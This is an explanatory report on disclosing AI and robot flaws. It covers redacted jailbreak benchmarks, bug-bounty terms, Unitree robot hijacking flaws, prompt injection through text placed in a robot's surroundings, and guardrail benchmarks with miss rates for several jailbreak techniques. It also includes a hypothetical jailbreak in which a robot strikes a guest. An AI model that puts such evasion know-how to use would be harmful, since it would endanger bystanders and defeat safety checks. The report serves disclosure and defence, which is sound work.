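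In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made rewritten versions of harmless proteins and concluded that current AI design tools could not reliably keep a protein working while hiding it from biosecurity screening. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get past screening by ordering a redesigned gene in short pieces. They reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of the four updated programs reliably caught pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and that newer versions of the other two also improved. But they expect this kind of screening to fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

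Much of this success came from ordinary coordinated disclosure. The team first told the software's makers, who could fix most of the problem, and the public learned afterwards. The approach from biology added a restriction that stayed in place after the fix. This made sense because the updates were incomplete and some suppliers don't screen orders at all. A collection of designs showing which programs had caught each one would help anyone looking for a gap.

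Keeping the collection private can't make up for weak screening elsewhere, because an attacker who can easily get past a supplier may not need a secret method. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, a policy paper from 2026, describes a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the industry's biosecurity consortium.

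### Redaction in AI papers

AI researchers have begun to hold back attack details in similar ways. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak test of eight models that anyone can download (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). It gave each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then altered by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% for the plain requests to 19% for the altered ones.

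The report contains an overall grade for each model, the scoring rules and the measured error rates of the automated judge. MLCommons withholds the prompts, the code that generates them and the names of the attacks it used. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see this material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

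They also had reason to keep the exact test prompts from developers, who could train a model to refuse those prompts without making it any safer in general. This would justify hiding the prompts even if they were harmless.

MLCommons's publication plans differ by type of harm. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. It examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give reliable margins of error, which it could not yet do for any type of harm. This approach is sensible because it considers who could use each detail to help as well as who could misuse it.

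*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) takes a less formal approach, omitting the prompts that jailbroke models but offering them to researchers on request. Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, used one AI model to attack three others in conversations of up to ten messages. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them at the first message.

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, reasoning that the general types of pretext that worked were already well known. The paper names those types, and Owiredu-Ashley also released the attacking model and its code. Readers can therefore produce similar prompts, which limits what redacting the exact ones can achieve (how much it slows an automated attacker is a larger question). The policy also kept the exact prompts from the developers, who could have trained their models against them.

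| | DNA-screening study | Maple and colleagues | Owiredu-Ashley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | General method and detection rates | Overall grades, pooled results and scoring rules | Attacking model, code, scores and types of pretext |
| Restricted | Sensitive data and software | Prompts, attack code and detailed results for each model | Successful prompts and two of the five test goals |
| Told before publication | Makers and users of the screening software | Working-group members and outside experts | No vendor |
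| Who grants access | An expert committee at IBBIS | MLCommons | The author |

Polyakov and Kuznetsov's paper on their chatbot jailbreak falls between the last two columns because they told OpenAI first but redacted what they published.

### Checking, gatekeeping and clues

Restricting a method makes the result harder to check. In the MLCommons test, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models might be robust, might have misunderstood the altered prompts, or might refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The automated judge could also have made mistakes, since it tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. An outsider with the prompts and answers could start to test these explanations. Without them, readers depend on MLCommons and those it gives access. When the report appeared, the only outside scrutiny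 of the attack code had come from one member organisation.

Repeating the work matters even more for *ADVERSA*, because Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of model and goal only once. Someone who writes new prompts and gets a different result can't tell whether the models have improved or the prompts were worse.

The people who control access may also have a stake in the findings. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, co-wrote the *Science* paper and the 2026 follow-up. Several other authors work for companies that make or use screening software, and Microsoft paid for the archive. There is no sign that any of them has abused this, and it is hard to see who else would have had the expertise. Still, a critic who suspects that the updates work less well than reported has to request access from an organisation that helped produce the findings. IBBIS could reduce the problem by regularly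 publishing how many requests it receives and refuses, and by letting applicants appeal to someone outside the project.

The conflict is sharper when a company controls information about its own product, for example by requiring finders in its AI bounty programme to sign non-disclosure terms.

Vetting can also exclude useful people. A committee that asks for an applicant's affiliation will approve a university professor more readily than someone like Owiredu-Ashley, who worked without institutional support. Independent researchers do a good deal of robot security work, and some have no employer to vouch for them.

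Redaction may also leave useful information public. Fouchier had described his H5N1 result to a hall of flu specialists three months before the US government announced the board's advice. Wittmann and colleagues withheld their supplementary data in 2026 and identified the screening programs only by number, but their charts show roughly how much a fragment has to differ from the natural protein before each program starts to miss it. Makers of screening software need this information to improve their programs, but an attacker could also learn from it.

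Finders could test a redaction before relying on it by giving the edited paper to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the attack and timing how long the colleague takes to rebuild it. If it takes only an afternoon, the redaction mainly inconveniences honest readers, whereas a rebuild that takes months gives the finder a much better reason to set up managed access. Beal's team used a similar measure to decide who would get access.

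### How far the comparison with machines holds

Attacks on machines sometimes meet both conditions for withholding. Unitree says it can't repair the radio link on existing G1 humanoids, and a working tool for hijacking that link would stay dangerous for as long as people use those robots. Downloadable AI models create a similar problem. As Maple and colleagues point out, nobody can patch every copy from a central place, so a jailbreak may keep working on robots that run an old copy long after the developer has released a better one.

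Both biology and robotics also have a physical stage at which someone can intervene. Alexanian observed on the Microsoft podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which gives DNA suppliers a chance to refuse. On a robot, a limit on speed or force can block a dangerous action regardless of the prompt that led to it. But someone with a jailbreak may find a suitable robot already operating in a hotel lobby, while someone with a dangerous sequence still needs DNA and a laboratory.

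Skill also makes a large difference. Most people could use a published sentence that makes a robot ignore its safety rules, but most readers of a published recipe for a pathogen could not use it. Ikonomova and colleagues found that even testing their harmless designs took significant time, technical ability and resources. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory with the very low cost of using an AI model for hacking.

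This strengthens the argument for withholding the sentence, unless people would soon stumble on it anyway, as with the reworded requests in the RoboPAIR study. The 2025 Bluetooth exploit for Unitree's robots was probably a better candidate for withholding, because finding it required extracting hidden keys from the firmware, while using it only required running the finders' code.

Withholding a method also works better when few people are trying to misuse it. Diggans told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins, while attacks on computers happen all the time. If very few people want to misuse a method and most of them lack the skill, restricting one document might stop them all. Thousands of people attack connected devices for money or amusement, so one of them is more likely to work out the withheld part.

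The worst outcome is also larger in biology, because an engineered virus could spread around the world, while a hijacked robot can only hurt people within its reach. Biologists' reasons for secrecy would be hard to use to justify permanently withholding a spoken jailbreak that affects one model of robot. They apply better to code that spreads by itself from robot to robot, especially if the robots are strong and their owners have no fix.

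Happe and colleagues suggest that review boards should assess the most dangerous hacking tools before anyone publishes them, as biologists do with some experiments. In their view, an AI model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own should never be openly released, and researchers should test it only in isolation. A board could apply the same rule to self-spreading robot exploits. It would have to work quickly, because attackers might find the flaw during a long review.

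Makris and Finisterre could have published a warning about the Bluetooth flaw and given the working code only to vetted testers. Unitree seemed to speed up its repairs after the code came out, but it's unclear whether it would have done so after a warning like this. A redacted report might have worked almost as well if the company was responding to press coverage, but withholding the code would have removed the pressure if it acted because anyone could now attack its customers.

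Unlike potential victims of a new virus, owners of machines can switch the danger off. A redacted disclosure must therefore still name the affected products and describe the precautions, even when these details give an attacker a clue.

Secrecy about a robot flaw also has a natural end, because the flaw stops mattering once the last affected robots have been updated or scrapped. IBBIS can release its data when the risk has fallen, but nobody knows when that will be, because ricin will always be toxic. Someone who finds a robot flaw could promise to publish the method once no vulnerable robots remain, and ask an outside reviewer to look at the case every year until then. The reviewer would need the power to release more detail if the vendor had stopped working on a fix. Otherwise, the vendor could keep the method secret by leaving the robots as they are.

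## Where AI and robot flaws can be reported today

How AI companies treat a report depends largely on the kind of flaw it describes. Companies with clear rules for AI flaws nearly always accept reports of flaws that expose customer data, and they handle them through some form of coordinated disclosure. They are much less likely to accept reports of jailbreaks, and the programmes that pay for jailbreaks make finders promise to keep them secret. Academic researchers, by contrast, often publish attacks on language models without saying whether they warned the developer.

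### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, and checked reporting platforms, search engines and each company's website for its policy. They found that 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Another 16% published rules for reports but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. They found no reporting channel for the remaining 36%.

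Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these companies accepted or excluded each type.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
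| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a model stating falsehoods) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies seem to care more about what an attacker gains than about whether AI was involved. A finder might therefore do better to report a robot jailbreak as "a stranger can take control of this machine", which sounds like a missing permission check, rather than as a jailbreak.

The most common reasons for excluding an AI flaw were that it had no clear security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Five companies objected that such flaws are hard to reproduce. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when a reported prompt fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong or the prompt works about once in a hundred attempts.

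An unreliable attack is a problem for the people checking reports, but it can still be dangerous. A person standing beside a robot in a hotel lobby may have time to make 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Google also told finders that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is often true of a chatbot, where only the person who breaks the safeguards sees the answer, but a jailbroken robot can also affect the people around it.

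Some companies may act on reports of AI flaws even if their policies don't mention them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Companies were also revising their policies quickly. Piao and colleagues recorded 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, and seven companies addressed AI flaws for the first time in the last eight months of that period.

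The survey is less informative about robot makers. Piao and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to smaller companies that build products from other companies' AI components. Their preliminary look suggested that such companies had not yet written rules for AI flaws.

### What researchers do before publishing

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security published between 2019 and 2024. They checked the sections where researchers usually discuss ethics, then searched for words such as "disclose" and "contact". None of the papers reported any coordinated disclosure. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and about two-thirds of the 80 came with public code.

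Some of these researchers had nobody obvious to warn. Many had attacked small models they had trained themselves, or old ones that anyone can download, such as Google's BERT. But papers on OpenAI's proprietary models did not mention warning anyone either. A few researchers may have contacted a developer without saying so in their papers. The sample included defences as well as attacks, and Lent and colleagues did not search for jailbreak papers by name, so the figure for jailbreaks may be above zero.

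A later survey found a similar pattern. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers about AI systems that hack computers on their own. In nine, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the model's developer. Only one paper described a new flaw in conventional software, and the researchers had told the vendor. A single case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people in this field follow the custom of reporting software flaws and don't think of a jailbreak as something to report.

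Of the 54 teams, 21 also released their code, and another six printed their attack prompts. Only four said they had withheld or restricted their code for security reasons. Publishing code and prompts this way amounts to full disclosure, though few of these researchers argued for it as Makris and Finisterre might. They seem simply to have followed the academic habit of sharing their work.

In 2026 six leading security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that break their ethics rules, and four of them call for coordinated disclosure in at least some circumstances. Most of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed predate these rules, so it is too early to say whether they have had much effect.

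Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact a developer 60 to 90 days before publication. If nobody maintains a downloadable model, they suggest posting a notice on the site that hosts it or emailing the people who made it. They acknowledge that this becomes laborious when a study covers many models, because researchers have to write to each developer separately.

### One report, several recipients

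A shared form could remove much of the work of reporting AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems before introducing a new one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them and accepted reports only about their own products. Bodies such as CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, ran the other eight and accepted reports about anyone's products.

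The 12 reporting systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Three systems let finders stay anonymous, and in eight the recipients coordinated with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of the model and how the finder had accessed it, for example through the developer's website or inside another company's product. Most existing forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details.

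FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups in four steps:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In that last case the finder gets directions to the proper authorities and sends nothing through the tool, because possessing such material can itself be a crime.
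2. The finder describes the flaw and names the affected systems. Six answers are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it and stop there.
4. FLARE-AI uses the named systems to draw up a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses among them, and each one receives the same report through an official email address or a direct link to its own reporting system.

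The tool lets someone whose jailbreak works on three companies' models fill in one form instead of three. By default it keeps no copy of the report, so there is no central collection of unpatched flaws for attackers to steal. But each extra recipient could leak the report, a risk CERT/CC warns about with large embargoes.

It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. The main evidence so far comes from security researchers who tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but it can't require a developer to answer.

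Robot flaws are harder to handle with the tool. Longpre and colleagues consulted NVIDIA but no robot manufacturer, and they left flaws that pass from one company's model into another company's product for future work. Whoever finds a flaw must also name the right model, which an outsider may not know.

### Terms at five developers

The terms for reporting a flaw directly to a developer differ between companies. The table covers the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that accept jailbreaks, and three companies that have no such programme.

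| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Non-disclosure agreement | Publication by the finder | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats | Universal ones, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | Any affecting Claude Fable 5, from anyone | No | Yes, once the two sides agree on timing | Yes |
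| OpenAI, private campaigns | Selected types, such as biological, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | None | None | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

The first row is based on Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are the source for the cyber programme's conditions, OpenAI's agreement and Meta's exclusion of jailbreaks.

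Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude jailbreaks from their standing bounties. In its general bounty rules dated May 2026, Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead. OpenAI says it may still pay for other flaws that offer a direct path to harming users and have a specific fix. In a security notice that ran until June 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) told people to email both jailbreaks and prompt injections to its safety team.

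A company can exclude jailbreaks and still pay attention to AI security. Piao and colleagues put Google and Meta among the nine companies that do most to encourage reports of AI flaws. But because of the exclusion, someone with a serious jailbreak has to use a channel with no published standard for judging it and no promise of payment.

A finder can report a flaw by email without signing anything and may still be free to publish it, but may have less legal protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that searching for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage rules. A company's promise not to sue good-faith finders may not cover jailbreaks if its security policy excludes them.

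None of these arrangements helps operators much. Under its general bounty rules, Anthropic asks finders not to tell third parties even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. This is a normal condition for a flaw in Anthropic's own servers, which Anthropic can repair for everyone. If it applied the same condition to a jailbreak reported by email, the finder could not warn a hotel to turn off its robot's voice control while waiting for permission.

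### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets its model to answer a set of harmful questions about biology. Anthropic's page mentions only biological threats, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accepted applicants receive the questions and free use of a test version of the model. They can tell others that they are taking part, but not what they found. Anthropic grades each report by an internal rubric and can use or publish the material indefinitely.

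The cyber programme pays nothing but is far more open. Anthropic started it after the US government reportedly shut off access to Claude Fable 5 because of a cyber jailbreak, days after the model's launch. When Anthropic restored access, it invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne and published a draft scale for grading them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. The timing supports this, since Anthropic had a strong reason at that point to show the government that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. But the risks also differ. Biologists have good reasons to withhold some methods indefinitely, and a jailbreak that reliably produces weapons advice could be as dangerous as the advice itself. Anthropic also has to keep its questions secret, because they show which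 information it considers most useful to an attacker.

These reasons justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but they don't justify banning finders from describing a jailbreak in general terms after it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to lift that ban. A finder could say, for instance, that the fix took four months without revealing how to repeat the attack.

The rule about other companies is harder to defend. A participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor. But in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic encourages anyone who finds an ordinary security flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports.

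A finder who won't sign the agreement may be able to use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. The form is for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and is apparently open to anyone. It partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak. But the page sets no deadline for a reply or a fix, and gives no information on when the finder may publish.

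Strict non-disclosure agreements can also put off the people a company most needs. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X. If an agreement leads even a few skilled finders to do that, more dangerous prompts may become public than the agreement keeps secret.

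### What finders of robot flaws have done

Attacks on machines have reached the public in very different ways, as these four cases show.

| Attack | Warned before publication | Notice | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR, 2024 | AI companies, NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree | No dates given | Outline of the method and sample prompts, with code to follow |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaw, 2025 | Unitree | 129 days from first contact | Full analysis and working code |
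| Instructions placed in a robot's surroundings, 2025 | Vendors of the affected models | 45 days | Attack program; data only for accredited researchers |
| Unitree firmware-update flaw, 2026 | Nobody | None | Public record and a tool |

In the third case, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* that instructions written in a robot's surroundings, for example on a wall, can get the model controlling it to plan harmful actions. They ran their tests in simulation so that nobody could get hurt. They gave vendors 45 days, which is CERT/CC's default, but were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper.

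Li and colleagues released the program that writes the attacks but limited the collection of harmful instructions to accredited researchers. Readers can use the program to produce new examples, as they can with Owiredu-Ashley's attacking model, so the restriction mainly stops people who would copy a ready-made example but wouldn't set up the software.

They sent their warning to the model vendors, which made sense because the test was simulated and involved no particular robot. But a robot maker could also have used the warning, for instance to stop its machines from treating any text they see as an order, without waiting for a better model. Of the four teams, only RoboPAIR's warned both model developers and robot makers.

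The two Unitree flaws were in the robots' own software, so the people who found them did not need to involve a model developer. Unitree set up a security address in May 2025, which gave people who find conventional flaws in its robots a clearer place to report them.

### A jailbreak that is dangerous only in someone else's robot

Suppose a spoken sentence makes a hotel's humanoid robot swing its arm at a guest. The robot's maker rents its AI model from another company. The model only issued a command to move an arm quickly, which would be harmless as text on a screen and reasonable in an empty room.

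The finder could try the model's developer first, but the report would fit badly into any of the programmes above. The biological ones don't apply. Anthropic's cyber safeguards are meant to block requests to sabotage power supplies, transport or medical devices "via digital means", so its cyber programme might accept a jailbreak that helps someone hack a factory, but the person in the hotel has only spoken to the robot and hasn't hacked anything.

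OpenAI's public bounty comes closer because it can cover flaws that directly harm users, but the guest isn't the model's user. The bounty also calls for a specific remedy, and the best one here might be a limit on the arm's speed near people, which only the robot's maker can add. Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes other companies' systems, so a finder couldn't report the robot itself under it.

The robot's maker is the more natural place to report a flaw, but it may blame the model. The maker and the model's developer could then each send the finder to the other. If the maker has no rules for handling AI flaws, its staff may not know whether the report belongs with security, product safety or customer support.

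Piao and colleagues suggest that a company whose product is built on someone else's model should either accept reports about the model and pass them on, or name the AI services it uses and direct finders to the right policies. Boston Dynamics and Google could do this for the Atlas humanoid by sharing one reporting address. Google would then have to judge a report by what the robot did, even if the text behind the action looked harmless.

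Until such arrangements are common, CERT/CC is probably the best place to start for someone who finds a flaw in a robot but doesn't know whose model it runs, because CERT/CC is used to working with several vendors at once. The AI Incident Database would also take the report, but listing the flaw there won't by itself get the robot repaired.

The finder can make the report harder to reject by sending a video of the robot and, if available, a log of the commands it received. The video shows that someone could get hurt, and the log lets the developer check which commands its model issued and the robot's maker check why its software allowed them.

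## Whether the flaw can be fixed, and how fast

An embargo protects people only if someone uses the time to reduce the danger. A vendor might repair its servers, or an operator might move a robot out of a hotel lobby. If nobody can do anything like this, the embargo only postpones the danger, and owners keep using a machine they might have switched off. People who argue about disclosure often have different assumptions about whether a flaw can be repaired. Project Zero's deadlines suit products that vendors can patch, while biologists worry about methods that no patch will make harmless.

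### When publication helps defenders more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) when publishing research that people could misuse does more to prevent misuse than to help it. They argue that publication matters less if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it. It helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, which they call a "Goldilocks zone". Working code widens this zone to include people with very little skill.

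The benefit to defenders depends on five things:

- whether they would have learned of the problem without the publication
- whether they can understand and apply what they read
- how many more people will start looking for a solution
- whether an effective solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness is part of the system's basic design
- how hard it is to spread the solution to everyone who needs it

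Disclosure usually works for software because a vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers may install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness that the researcher Matt Blaze published in 2003. Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He warned that only replacing the whole master-key system would fully prevent the attack, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

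Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected publication to favour attackers more often in AI than in computer security. However, many of their examples involve people using AI tools against society, such as the criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No company can issue a patch that stops people from trusting a familiar voice. A robot's maker can often change the robot, so Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism may not apply. Their analysis also covers only publication's effects on misuse, and they say it should be one input to a decision. An owner's right to know about a flaw would have to be weighed separately.

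### One robot, two speeds of repair

In 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining a Unitree G1 and found that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control of it. The attack required a secret key unique to each robot, but anyone with a free account could get that key from Unitree's cloud service without proving they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could exploit further flaws in the robot's firmware. Laflamme also found a separate flaw in the G1's AI chat service that let someone already on the robot's network run their own programs.

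A hijacked G1 could pass the Bluetooth attack on to another, although Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room. The dates below come from Laflamme's timeline (as Paganini quotes it), The Hacker News, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Laflamme discovers that the cloud service gives out other owners' keys |
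| 1 July to 6 August | Unitree adds a check that the account belongs to the robot's owner |
| 6 August | Unitree pays $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chat-service flaw |
| 27 August | Laflamme publishes a detailed technical account |
| 28 August | The press can find no confirmed firmware version that fixes either flaw |
| 1 September | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack |

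Laflamme praised Unitree's security team and eventually received $6,700 in rewards. Publication came 88 to 118 days after the discovery, depending on the day in May, which is close to Project Zero's standard period. In 2025, by contrast, Unitree spoke of "quarters or years".

The embargo was useful because Unitree repaired the cloud service before the public learned how to exploit it. The repair protected every G1 at once from the attack in the form Laflamme had demonstrated. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to attackers without credentials. By the time the record appeared, however, an attacker needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier.

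Anyone who had collected keys before July could still use them, and the cloud check did not fix the flaw in the chat service. Laflamme published five days before the firmware update came out. If he had waited slightly longer, careful owners could have installed it first, but he may not have known the release date. He has not tested the update, so owners still lack independent confirmation that it works.

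SharkNinja, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, had a flaw that was easier to fix. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two of its vacuums and used a digital certificate from one to control the other, including the live camera on models that had one. On one part of the network, he saw about 674,000 vacuums that seemed to have the command feature he had exploited, but he did not take control of them. SharkNinja fixed the permissions on its cloud service by 20 July 2026, and owners didn't have to install anything. The vacuums had no remaining flaw like those in the G1's firmware, so tokay0 had little reason to keep the method secret after that.

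A firmware update has to reach each machine, and the update system may itself be weak. The flaw Makris found in Unitree's update protection appeared to affect all the company's current products in February 2026, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Because of that flaw, Unitree's encryption does little to hide what an update contains. A skilled attacker could probably compare version 1.5.5.0 with the previous one and work out what Unitree had fixed, even if Laflamme had published nothing. Releasing a firmware fix therefore begins to disclose the flaw it repairs, and owners need a clear notice to install it on the same day.

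Robot makers in general appear to lag behind AI software makers in fixing flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of publicly known flaws on 2 December. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot flaws, or 49.8%, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have fixes that nobody has confirmed, as the G1's flaws did for a time. But owners can't install a fix they don't know about, so poor announcements are a problem in themselves.

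### Filters for a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change it for every customer at once. The quickest change is often to add a classifier, a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it judges harmful. Anthropic used one to end the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The main question for disclosure is whether a classifier that stops the reported jailbreak also stops similar ones.

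*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best recent evidence on robots. It compares six guardrails, which are checks outside the model that block or correct unsafe requests, plans or actions. The team gave an AI agent in a simulated home 300 unsafe instructions, covering dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and disguised each one with five known jailbreak techniques. The agent also received 300 safe tasks, to show how often the guardrails interfered. OpenAI's GPT-4o planned the actions in the main tests.

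Two of the guardrails were classifiers, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard. These are the shares of attacks each missed when given only the instruction's text.

| Jailbreak technique | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by EMBGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the instruction so that it sounds harmless | 67% | 35% |
| Inventing a context, such as a fictional test | 38% | 29% |
| Demanding the steps even if the model refuses | 24% | 8% |
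| Adding a short string that an automated search has found | 56% | 29% |
| RoboPAIR | 15% | 65% |

Llama Guard and EMBGuard had almost opposite weaknesses. A developer that tested only against RoboPAIR might think Llama Guard had nearly solved the problem, or might reject EMBGuard even though it was better at stopping every other technique. Running both classifiers would miss at most 15% of the RoboPAIR attacks, since each attack would have to get past Llama Guard too, but would also block more safe instructions.

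Wang and colleagues compared existing classifiers and did not measure how much one would improve after its developer trained it on a new report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could still be right that some defences learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. However, a determined person may be able to do more than these attacks did. RoboPAIR refined its prompts against the planning model, without adapting them to the guardrail. An attacker who can see when a guardrail blocks a request could keep changing the request until it gets through.

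Results varied less across attack techniques when the safety filters checked the agent's plan instead of the instruction. Llama Guard missed between 41% and 48% of attacks, depending on the technique, and EMBGuard missed between 35% and 43%. This makes sense because a plan to start a fire looks much the same however someone got the model to produce it. But average protection was slightly worse, and Llama Guard blocked 22% of safe instructions instead of 3%. A developer could use a plan check to reduce the damage from unfamiliar techniques, but the check would need to be much more accurate than these two.

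A finder who reports a jailbreak should send the developer several varied examples if possible. The developer can train a classifier on some and test it on the rest. If the classifier blocks only the examples it was trained on, the fix works little better than a list of forbidden prompts.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a robot may keep using an old copy until the robot's maker replaces it. A jailbreak report is then most useful when it goes to the company that built the model into the robot, even if another company trained the model.

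That company can act without waiting for a better model. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-source model, and the guardrails and their settings ranked in exactly the same order overall as with GPT-4o. A robot maker can therefore add a guardrail without the help of the model's developer. It still has to install the guardrail on existing robots, which raises the same problems as firmware does.

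A guardrail can't stop someone who runs their own copy of a model on their own drone, because they can leave the guardrail out. An embargo won't do much about such an attacker either. It helps mainly when a robot's maker could still protect the people nearby.

Downloadable models also make hosted ones easier to attack. The automated search in the table above ran on a small downloadable model, and the team then used the resulting strings against GPT-4o. Without a guardrail, 53% of those attempts ended in harm. An attacker can practise this way without the hosted model's developer seeing the early attempts, so the developer can't rely on its own logs to catch a new attack in time.

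### Limits outside the model

An independent limit on the robot's actions could contain many jailbreaks at once, including some no one has found yet. It would also make a late or incomplete fix to the model less dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that every guardrail reduced harm, but the most protective one made the agent almost useless.

| Guardrail | How it works | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Running time on safe tasks, compared with no guardrail |
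|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | |
| AgentSpec | Applies fixed rules to each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 times |
| Llama Guard, text only | Reads the instruction before planning | 20.1% | 2.7% | At most 1.15 times |
| RoboSafe | Uses a language model to check each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 times |

The other three fell in between. EMBGuard cut harmful outcomes to 19.7% when it read only the text of the instruction. MADRA, in which several AI agents debate each instruction, cut them to 13.4%, and RoboGuard, which sends unsafe plans back for revision, cut them to 23.9%. MADRA and RoboGuard made safe tasks take more than 2.5 times as long.

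If one in 1,000 instructions to a hotel robot were an attack, Llama Guard would block about 27 legitimate requests for each attack it faced, and RoboSafe would block about 909. Most hotels would probably switch RoboSafe off within a day. With RoboSafe, the agent completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

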